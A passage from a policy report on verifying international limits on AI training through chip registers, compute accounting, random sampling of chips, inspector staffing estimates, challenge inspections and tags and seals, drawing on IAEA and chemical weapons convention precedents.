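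Shavit suggests that companies could start by publishing hashes of their training transcripts. He points out that this would not prove that they had trained nothing else. A correct declaration could therefore still omit an important training run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way round this, which they call "compute accounting". A data centre would register what its chips did, let inspectors verify the entries, and then show that too little time was left over for a forbidden run. If *N* chips are available for *t* hours and inspectors have verified *V* chip-hours of permitted work, the unexplained remainder is

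*N* × *t* − *V*.

Running 10,000 chips for a 30-day month uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so a cheat using only the unexplained time would need almost two years. This is the same method as the nuclear operator's stocktaking, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly proposes that a joint secretariat compare reports of chip use with chip inventories.

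The method depends on an accurate *N*. Another 10,000 chips that nobody has declared would add 7.2 million chip-hours a month, enough for the whole training run. So the nuclear precedent gives good support for declaring chips, but it supports declaring training runs only if nearly all chips are already accounted for.

### The chips already sold

Baker's argument for completeness assumes that every chip was once at a declared location, which is untrue of any chip sold before the duty to declare began. Shavit acknowledged the problem of older chips but expected them to matter less as newer ones overtook them. That helps only once the new chips go into a register, and every year without one adds to the stock of chips that somebody would later have to find. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions of AI chips already existed and that they knew of no central tracking.

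The draft treaty of 2025 would give states 120 days to locate and list their larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is mainly about tamper-resistant devices that could enforce rules on a chip, but it also expects a "census" of chips based on chipmakers' sales records and any government registers. It says perfect coverage would be very difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records. But it suggests that a census could reduce the share of chips unaccounted for until they mattered no more than other marginal sources of computing power, such as consumer chips.

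Outside researchers have located a growing share of the world's AI chips without declarations. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only about 10 per cent of the chips produced, and a much smaller share of Google's, which the company keeps for its own data centres and has little reason to publicise. By 3 December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's database of data centres covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity (90 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 79 per cent). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts chips and the second computing capacity.

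Epoch finds the sites through news reports, satellite images, building permits and company statements, and usually has to infer which chips are inside. It warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may escape notice and together hold a significant amount of computing power. The 10,000-chip site described earlier, at 15 megawatts, would be well below that size.

More is known about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A directory of chip owners could therefore cover most of that capacity by starting with the records of these five American companies.

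Chips that their owners are already hiding would be the hardest to register. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites indictments and investigative reporting that point to diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Its median estimate for all chips smuggled to China through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total computing power. These chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes a single large training run difficult. But a twentieth of them, gathered in one place and running at the same 40 per cent efficiency as before, could complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

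## Routine inspections and random sampling

A declaration may list 100,000 chips or 12,000 containers of uranium, too many for inspectors to examine one by one. On a routine inspection, a visit to a declared site that implies no accusation, they usually check a random sample. A small sample can be enough because a cheat often has to falsify many items and inspectors need to find only one of them. Baker notes that the method works when a violation involves many items and the total number of items is not vastly larger. Sampling would be a poor way to find one missing warhead among thousands, but it is better suited to detecting a large training run, which occupies hundreds or thousands of chips.

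The owner must not be able to predict the choice, or the forbidden work would go on somewhere else. Inspection dates can be random too. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2022, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a site with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, but may make some routine visits unannounced. At factories that make reactor fuel, operators file their data almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check them. This guards against "borrowing", in which a state covers a shortage at one site with material from another during an inspection.

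Borrowing should be harder with chips, because an inspector can ask for a particular serial number. The operator might claim that the chip has just left the building, so Baker suggests that data centres keep every chip for a minimum period after it arrives, an idea he takes from the IAEA's rules for fuel deliveries.

### How much, how soon and how surely

Before inspectors can work out a sample size, they have to decide how large a violation they want to catch, how soon, and with what probability.

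For the IAEA, the amount is one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets a goal of detecting diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn used fuel into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal would take only seven to ten days, so the state could finish the parts before the next monthly inspection, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

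The agency's usual detection probabilities are 20, 50 and 90 per cent. According to Baker, its standard for the most sensitive material is 90 to 95 per cent.

Shavit uses a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 30-day monitoring period, close to the IAEA's goals for plutonium. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is harder to adapt to computing, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is set by unchanging physics, while the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model depends on developers' methods, which improve every year. Shavit also conceded in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

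Shavit's 30 days also start later than the IAEA's month, which is counted from the diversion, before a bomb exists. His period begins when training ends, and by then the owner already has the model and can copy it. He suggests that a Verifier who wants to step in earlier look for a fraction of the forbidden run. Looking for a quarter of it takes about four times as many checks.

### The IAEA's formula

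Suppose a store holds *N* containers, a cheat has emptied *d* of them, and inspectors open *n* at random. Each empty container has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The chance that all *d* escape is therefore about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspectors will accept a probability β of missing the violation, they set the two equal and solve for *n*:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

This is the basic formula in the 2022 glossary. To find *d*, the agency divides the amount it wants to detect by the average amount in a container. The formula is an approximation that makes the sample slightly larger than necessary, according to an IAEA technical manual (1982).

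The manual's example is a fuel factory with 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms of uranium each. The inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1,500 kilograms are missing. A cheat would have to empty 75 containers, so

*n* = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) ≈ 470.

Inspectors open 470 containers, about 4 per cent of the total. They would need to open 363 for a 90 per cent chance of detection, and only 36 for a 20 per cent chance. Raising the chance to 99 per cent would take 715, almost twice as many as for 90 per cent, which is why an inspectorate rarely aims for near-certainty.

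A cheater might also take a little material from each of many containers. More containers would then hold less than declared, but each shortfall would be harder to detect. The IAEA therefore measures many containers quickly and roughly, and a few precisely.

### Shavit's formula

Shavit derived his formula from first principles, and it has two complications that a store of uranium does not. A training run goes on for months while inspectors come and go, and a chip that took part in it may hold no evidence. The evidence is a weight snapshot, which each chip saves at random moments. Let

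- *C* be the number of chips the Prover owns, and *a* the number of operations each can do in a day;
- *H* be the size of the run in FLOP, and *T* its length in days;
- *f* be the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day;
- *T*ₘ be the length of a monitoring period in days;
- *p* be the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.

A run of *H* operations over *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. A chip picked at random therefore has a chance of *H*/(*aTC*) of having taken part. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). Multiplying the two gives the chance *q* that a single check finds evidence:

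*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

If inspectors check *s* chips in every period, they make *sT*/*T*ₘ checks over the whole run, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*) raised to that power. Setting this equal to 1 − *p* gives

*s* = [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × *T*ₘ/*T*.

In one of Shavit's examples, the Prover owns 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. The forbidden run takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, his projection for a larger successor to Chinchilla. One chip would need about 114,600 days to complete it, and 314 chips would need a year. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 snapshots per day, 95 per cent of the participating chips, or about 298, will have saved at least one after 30 days. The fraction of the Prover's chips that hold evidence, *q*, is therefore 298 in 100,000, and detecting the run with 90 per cent probability takes 771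 checks a year, or roughly 64 a month.

The IAEA's formula gives nearly the same answer. With 298 "false" items among 100,000, and β = 0.1, *n* comes to 770. The agreement is no accident. The IAEA multiplies the chances that each false item escapes the sample, and Shavit multiplies the chances that each check misses a false item. When the false items and the sample are both small parts of the total, either method reduces to

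*n* ≈ (*N*/*d*) × ln(1/β).

With Shavit's settings, the number of checks a year is about 2.4 (ln 10 divided by 0.95) times the number of forbidden runs that the owner's chips could complete in a year. The 100,000 chips in the example could complete about 318 such runs, so the owner would face roughly 770 checks. Detecting smaller runs takes more checks because the same chips could complete more of them. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the same owner would face about 24,300 checks a year, or almost one for every four chips.

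Shavit's guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, *H*, of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Only snapshots from after that point in a run are evidence of a violation, because a developer with an earlier snapshot might have stopped at the limit. To be as sure of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the parties would have to halve the limit, which would double the number of checks to about 1,540. Shavit thinks that missing a run of less than twice the limit may matter little, because models improve slowly with extra computing.

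### Ways to lower the odds

Shavit considered whether a Prover could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each check would then be less likely to find a chip used in the run, but inspectors would make more checks before the run ended. The two effects almost cancel, so in his calculations, stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowered the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

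Shavit proves that using more chips for less time always raises the Prover's chance of being detected. The total amount of work is the same, so the run still produces about 11,500 snapshots on average. Many of the chips would hold no snapshot, but the snapshots are spread over more chips, which gives an inspector more places to find one. Chips are easier to inspect than uranium in this respect, since a single snapshot from the forbidden run is as incriminating as ten, whereas a container with a little uranium missing may look full.

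Several owners could also share a run, and a government might force its companies to do so. An inspector who audited only one of them would then see only a small part of the run. Shavit proposes monitoring all owners as if they were one. An example in the IAEA's 1982 manual shows why this works. Inspectors divide the fuel factory's stock into seven groups and take a sample from each that would be large enough if the whole theft had come from that group. For three different ways of dividing the theft among the groups, the chance that every sample misses it is between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent, just under the 5 per cent the inspectors had accepted. Similarly, if inspectors checked 0.77 per cent of every owner's chips each year, the owners would gain nothing by splitting the run.

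A Prover with a mixed stock of chips would use the fastest ones, because it would need fewer of them. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with containers that hold unequal amounts. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes a significant quantity from as few containers as possible. Inspectors can adjust for known differences by sampling the fuller containers more heavily. In the 1982 example, they open about 4 per cent of the 20-kilogram containers but 1 per cent of the 5-kilogram ones. Similarly, inspectors would check a chip three times as often if it were three times as fast. The rule of 2.4 would still give the total.

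### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the list of chips is complete, and Shavit relies on his chip-owner directory to ensure this. Even a small gap would matter, because 314 unlisted chips, or 0.3 per cent of the owner's 100,000, could train the entire example model in a year. By contrast, a nuclear operator who hides a few containers from the accounts gains only the material in them.

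Shavit's formula also assumes that every chip keeps a usable record and that inspectors can read it correctly. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of recognising it as false, and warns that the real detection probability depends on both. Shavit's formula covers only selection. If inspectors failed to recognise a random half of the incriminating snapshots they checked, they could compensate by doing twice as many checks. But if the Prover could fake training transcripts that fooled them every time, more checks would not help. Shavit also accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips from keeping snapshots, such as those used for climate modelling, until someone finds a reliable way to tell such work from training. The guarantee does not cover those chips.

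The third assumption, that the Prover uses every chip at full speed, makes the estimate more cautious. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier in this report, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and inspectors would need about 308 checks a year instead of 771.

Shavit's formula has no term for false alarms, although the IAEA usually plans for a false-alarm probability of about 1 per cent in its statistical tests. Suppose one in a thousand of a compliant owner's chips had a damaged log or a snapshot that did not match its transcript. With 771 checks a year, that owner would have a 54 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a way to settle such cases without treating each one as a violation, and an owner who had broken the rules would have an incentive to blame faulty hardware.

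### How many inspectors

Shavit used his formula to estimate the size of a worldwide inspectorate. He assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, the work would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

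The weakest number in the estimate is the 1,000 chips that each inspector would check in a year. An inspector would have to check about four chips every working day, confirming each one's serial number, copying its records and looking for physical tampering. Shavit thought this feasible if owners sent the chips to a central site, which would also keep inspectors out of their data centres. Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA's annual stocktaking covers about 140,000 items, or 500 for each of 280 inspectors. At that rate, Shavit would need 464 inspectors.

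The world's stock of chips has since passed Shavit's assumption. It exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grew at that pace from January, it would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026, compared with the 30 million implied by Shavit's assumptions. The conversion between chip types is approximate, but Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. The table applies the rule of 2.4 to this larger stock.

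| Stock of chips, in H100-equivalents | Limit on a run, in FLOP | Checks a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 10²⁵ | 232,000 | 232 |
| 40 million (late 2026) | 10²⁴ | 3.1 million | 3,060 |
| 40 million | 10²⁵ | 306,000 | 306 |
| 40 million | 10²⁶ | 31,000 | 31 |
| 40 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6,100 | 6 |

The last row corresponds to Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. A dozen inspectors would be enough even if the limit were set at half that size to be sure of catching a run as large as Grok 4. The burden on a single owner would be light. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would mean about 150 to 380 checks a year under the limit in the last row.

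The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the stock of chips. If both trends continue, the work of catching runs at the frontier will fall by almost half each year. The work of enforcing a fixed limit, however, will grow 2.6-fold a year, so the 306 inspectors in the table would have to increase to about 2,070 in two years. Better training methods will also let developers reach a given level of skill with smaller runs, so states that wanted to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to lower the limit as well. Shavit expected the most worrying runs to be near the frontier. If that is right, his method needs few inspectors, but it will need steadily more if a level of skill stays dangerous after it has become easy to reach.

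Baker used a slight variant of Shavit's formula. He assumed 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and estimated that 58,000 to 580,000 checks would be needed annually. The lower figure is less than half the number of items in his estimate for the IAEA, and the higher figure is about four times that number.

### Who would do the inspecting

Inspectors can work for the parties to a treaty or for an international body. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties in a database at Uppsala University. In agreements between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. In agreements among many states, international organisations supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that two governments can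 manage visits to each other, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. International inspectorates also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main check and site visits in support. However, the percentages only show what negotiators chose and don't measure which choice caught more violations.

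*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same database, scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START came first with 58.7, followed by New START with 56.8 and INF with 53.7, all treaties between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each side had the same reason and ability to demand thorough checks. They also find that agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. This is a reason for caution, because these are the agreements that most need an international inspectorate. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the score does not measure how many items inspectors examine or how likely they are to find a false one.

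Staffing could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 306 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $153 million, about as much as the IAEA's entire 2022 verification budget as reported by Baker. Most inspectors would not need a senior engineer's expertise, because a trained technician can read a serial number and look for signs of tampering. But judging whether a training transcript is genuine would require people whom AI companies also want to hire.

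## Challenge inspections: going where one suspects a violation

Random sampling can find violations only among the items on the inspectors' list. A developer who trained a forbidden model in an undeclared building would avoid all of Shavit's checks, so inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. The best-known procedure for this is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which one state demands a short-notice inspection of a place where it suspects another state of a violation.

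### The right to demand an inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand an inspection of any place that another member controls, declared or not. A member with doubts about another's compliance should first ask for an explanation, which the other state must give within ten days, but it can demand an inspection without waiting.

A demand for a challenge inspection goes to the head of the OPCW and to its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, and must include the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The council has 12 hours after receiving the demand to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires three quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and neither state in the dispute may take part. The inspection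 therefore goes ahead by default, and 11 council members can ensure that it does by not voting to stop it.

The suspected state must let the inspectors in, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can propose alternatives to full access and negotiate with the inspectors over what they will see, which is called managed access. The inspectors' report records how far the state cooperated. Afterwards the council considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

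Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that an inspection may last up to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. His volume records a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries. One of them, John Walker of the British Foreign Office, reported that trial inspections at British government sites had shown that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

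### A right that no state has used

No state had demanded a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had instead asked the OPCW to arrange missions case by case, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

One possible explanation is that the threat of an inspection has been enough to deter violations. The OPCW's 2022 edition of the same *Update* describes challenge inspections as "key deterrent elements" of the convention. But deterrence does not seem to be the whole explanation, because states have still suspected violations. Tucker notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, yet nobody demanded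 an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one of the targets.

Tucker gives other reasons a government might not demand an inspection. The accused state could retaliate by demanding one itself. The accuser must also explain the basis for its suspicion, which could expose its spies or the messages it has intercepted.

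A challenge inspection may also find nothing conclusive. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as obvious as shells filled with poison, and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. The accuser might then have only discrepancies to support a grave public charge. He also warned that a poorly run first inspection could damage the credibility of the whole system.

Governments seldom explain why they did not demand an inspection, so the evidence cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. But the case-by-case missions suggest that states often wanted the facts without a confrontation. In 2002 the American official John Bolton complained that some members wrongly treated challenge inspections as little better than an abuse of political power.

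Some officials and analysts feared at the time that the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody used it soon. The OPCW still trains for it, but many members have neglected their own preparations. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

Funding is another difficulty. The 2002 workshop discussed an imaginary case in which the OPCW needed 30 inspectors at short notice and had to cut routine visits to pay for them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share.

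### Three related inspections

Nuclear agreements provide for three other kinds of non-routine inspection. They differ from challenge inspections in who can start them and how easily someone can stop them.

| Inspection | Who starts it | Grounds | How it can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | A member state | Suspected violation | 31 of 41 council members vote against it |
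| Special inspection (standard IAEA agreement) | The IAEA | Other information is not enough to verify compliance | The state refuses, and risks a report to the UN Security Council |
| Complementary access (Additional Protocol) | The IAEA | A question or inconsistency, or a check on sites declared under the protocol | The state says it cannot provide access, and must offer a substitute |
| On-site inspection (comprehensive test ban, not in force) | A member state | A suspected nuclear explosion | 22 of 51 council members withhold approval |

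The IAEA had the power to make special inspections long before Iraq's secret programme was discovered, but it has seldom used it. Baker cites experts who say that, in practice, the agency needs credible evidence of a serious violation first, which is awkward because the purpose of an inspection is to collect evidence. It did not make a special inspection in Syria even after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor there.

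The IAEA needs less justification for complementary access. With 24 hours' notice, it can visit the mines, equipment factories and other places that a state must declare under an Additional Protocol, although it may not check them "mechanistically or systematically". It can also ask to go anywhere else in the country, but must start with environmental sampling there. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for particles of nuclear material. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency in some other way, for instance at a neighbouring location.

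The test ban treaty reverses the chemical convention's voting rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its council must approve an inspection, so 22 abstentions or votes against would block it. If the council approved, inspectors would look for radioactive material, underground cavities and the small tremors that follow an explosion.

### Why the accuser matters

Baker treats challenge inspections and complementary access as the same thing under different names, the first used by the Chemical Weapons Convention and the second by the IAEA. Both can take inspectors to undeclared places, but a challenge inspection requires one government to accuse another, and the OPCW's staff cannot start one themselves. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its head reminded members that the staff "cannot initiate any investigation" and that only states could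 act on credible allegations.

The IAEA can request complementary access on its own authority to clear up an inconsistency, without accusing anyone, but in practice it depends heavily on governments for leads. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what proved to be secret nuclear facilities. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. A government that passes on a tip can stay in the background, which makes retaliation against it harder.

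The two procedures also differ in how much they have been used. Inspectors used complementary access to take samples at three suspected sites in Iran, and at all three they found uranium particles of human origin that Iran struggled to explain. No state had been willing to use challenge inspections under Article IX of the chemical convention, so negotiators who confused the two and copied Article IX into an AI treaty would be copying an unused procedure. Even complementary access has a short record. Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons programmes, since he knows of no state that tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while under one. His case for inspecting undeclared sites rests on that record alone.

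The IAEA's procedure looks like the better model, but the leading AI powers might be less willing to accept it. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States, China and Russia have no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards. All three have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they have legally agreed to challenge inspections anywhere on their territory. In their missile treaties, Washington and Moscow let each other inspect only declared sites. An AI agreement between two governments would also need a neutral agency if anyone other than the rival government were to request inspections.

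### What the AI proposals took over

Shavit's chip checks are routine inspections, which require no suspicion and reach only the chips in his directory. Baker's outline of chip accounts goes further and includes measures at "arbitrary locations". He also described inspections for undeclared chips inside declared data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms and compare some of their identifiers with the register. They would use detection equipment to look for chips in rooms that supposedly had none, and check the building against its reported floor plan for secret rooms. Other inspectors would stand at the exits in case anyone tried to move chips out. Most of these measures would work just as well in an undeclared building, if inspectors could get in.

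For nuclear sites, Baker divides the search into two steps. Cheap methods that raise many false alarms, such as studying satellite images, identify suspicious places, and expensive but reliable inspections then determine whether there is a violation. He compares this to pooled testing for a disease, in which a laboratory tests many people's samples together and retests individuals only if the pool is positive. The scheme works only if the inspection can show whether a violation occurred. A swab from a centrifuge hall often can, but it is much less clear that a visit to a data centre would.

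### A suspected secret data centre

Suppose a state suspects another of training a forbidden model on 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. The imaginary poison-gas case in Tucker's volume illustrates the kind of evidence it might have. An American doctor reports meeting a worker who said his factory was making poison gas. American intelligence intercepts a telephone call in which two managers argue about a shortage of ingredients, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. None of this is proof, but in the story it is enough for the United States to demand an inspection.

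An informant, an intercepted call or an infrared image could also point to a data centre. Such evidence of a violation would be weaker, because lawful computing can produce the same heat and use as much power. The case for entry is much stronger if states must declare every large group of AI chips and the building does not appear in any declaration. Inspectors would then only have to establish whether the chips were there.

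Even 12 hours' notice of an inspection gives the owner ample time to remove the direct evidence of what the chips had computed. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a trillion-weight model (two terabytes) in less than half an hour. Cutting the power clears the chips' working memory, and deleting an encryption key can make the stored data unreadable.

The chips themselves would take longer to move. Assume that each server holds eight chips and weighs 130 kilograms, and that two workers need 20 minutes to take it out and load it. The warehouse then contains 1,250 servers with a total weight of about 160 tonnes, and 40 workers could empty it in 21 hours. That would be fast enough to defeat either of the existing procedures:

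- Complementary access comes with 24 hours' notice.
- In a challenge inspection, the state may keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land. It must start recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours of their landing, but with 12 hours' notice before that, it could have a full day to move things unrecorded.

States with an Additional Protocol accept two hours' notice for some inspections of declared nuclear facilities. The same 40 workers could remove only about a tenth of the servers in that time. An AI treaty would therefore need much shorter notice than either procedure gives for undeclared places, or some way to watch the exits from the moment an inspection is demanded. The START treaty offers a precedent for watching exits, but only by inspectors already at the site, who could patrol the perimeter and search vehicles as they left.

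If the owner did empty the building, inspectors would still find a power supply of 15 megawatts, a matching cooling system and rows of vacant racks. Drawing on the British trials, Walker advised looking for such anomalies and following the paperwork. Electricity bills, delivery notes and maintenance records could show that the site had recently held thousands of chips, and staff might confirm it. This evidence could support a finding that the state had run an undeclared data centre, but inspectors would learn little from it about which model the chips had trained.

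A nuclear inspector in the same position could still take swabs, because centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles that may remain after someone removes the machines. Baker lists this among the major differences between the two fields and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. The heat from a training run soon disperses, and nothing on the walls or floor shows what the chips were computing. Shavit's weight snapshots would be a substitute only if the chips supported them and were still there to examine.

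Under complementary access, the IAEA's rights at an arbitrary location start with sampling. Computing leaves no traces to sample, so an AI treaty with the same wording would begin with a test that could not detect anything. Access to a neighbouring building would not be much of a substitute. Inspectors would need the right to enter and examine the equipment from the start, which is more than states conceded in the 1990s. Baker reports that during the negotiations many states worried about intrusive searches and about whether their constitutions would allow access to private property. He suggests that AI inspections could respect privacy by covering data centres and leaving out homes, but inspectors looking for a hidden data centre would not know in advance whether a building was one.

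The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for challenge inspections and partly avoids the problem by making the chips themselves evidence of a violation. After its deadline for moving chips into monitored facilities, a large group of chips anywhere else would violate the treaty, whatever the owner had used them for.

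A search for chips works best at large sites. The 314 chips that could complete Shavit's example training run in a year would fit into 40 servers and draw about half a megawatt, and 40 workers could remove them from the building in 40 minutes.

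## Tags, seals and chain of custody

Inspectors who find 10,000 AI chips in a building still have to establish whether a state has declared them. Chips of the same model look alike, so the owner could claim that these are in transit between two declared data centres. Arms control has three tools for this kind of problem. A tag is a mark or feature that identifies one item and is hard to copy or move. A seal shows whether someone has opened or altered something, but does not stop them from doing so. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who has held an item since a known starting point.

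Tags and seals depend on each other. A tag identifies a container but does not show whether its contents have changed. A seal shows that nobody has opened the container, but without a tag, the owner could present a different container with an intact seal. Neither is of much use unless a reliable witness saw what went into the container. Together, the tag, seal and witness give inspectors continuity of knowledge, a justified confidence that nothing changed between two checks, so they do not have to measure everything again on each visit.

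### A ban on untagged weapons

Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a total ban is easier to verify than a limit. A single sighting of a banned missile proves a violation, but if the treaty allows 100 missiles, the one sighted may be among those allowed. In their example, inspectors find thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at another in June and fifty at another in December. The state could have 120 missiles, or it could have fifty and move them around.

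The tagging proposal was to make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows missiles and attach one to each permitted missile. This turns the limit into a ban on missiles without a valid tag, so finding one is enough to prove a violation. Inspectors don't have to count the whole force or learn all its locations, which a state would be reluctant to reveal to a possible attacker.

Fetter and Garwin wanted a tag that revealed no other secrets and that the owner could not copy, imitate from a distance or move to another weapon unnoticed. It also had to be on a part that is hard to remove or hide, such as a tank's turret, so that a limit on tagged turrets would amount to a limit on tanks. A tag on the fender would be useless because the fender comes off easily.

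A later chapter, *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990), calculates how much more likely inspectors are to detect a violation if nobody can copy the tags. Suppose a state may have 20,000 tanks at 50 sites, but adds 10 per cent more and paints them with numbers already used on other tanks. Inspectors visit two random sites a week and read a tenth of the numbers at each. To prove a violation they must find the same number twice, and they have about a 50 per cent chance of doing so within a year. If nobody can copy the tags, the extra tanks have none, and a visit to a single site has a 98 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

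Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags cannot reveal a hidden stockpile, although they force a cheat to store, test and repair the hidden weapons separately from the legal ones. They did not expect inspectors ever to find an untagged missile on a visit, because a guilty state would sooner delay or refuse the inspection, and the refusal would then be the evidence. Tags also cannot make up for a vague definition. If a treaty limited the number of soldiers and required each to carry an identity card, an armed man in uniform without a card might be a police officer. An AI treaty would have the same problem with powerful gaming chips.

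### Seals, factory gates and warheads

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a tag that met most of these requirements. Technicians covered a serial number with glitter paint and photographed how the flakes reflected light from several angles. Nobody could reproduce the pattern. But the negotiators of START and New START settled for serial numbers that each side applied to its own missiles with its own technology. Missiles are few and large, and each side could also watch them by satellite, so verification did not depend on the tag alone.

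The IAEA makes far more use of seals. Its best-known seal is a metal cap, about the size of a coin, that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a container's lid. The agency photographs the unique markings inside each cap before issuing it. An inspector later removes the cap and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the photograph. Newer seals use a loop of optical fibre, and some record the time whenever anyone opens the loop. According to Baker, the agency verified about 25,000 seals a year around 2020.

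A state with enough skill and time can defeat a seal secretly, so the IAEA combines seals with other checks. A state can also break a seal openly. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its plutonium facilities and soon expelled the inspectors. Other countries knew at once, as the seals were meant to ensure, but the seals could not physically stop North Korea from moving the plutonium.

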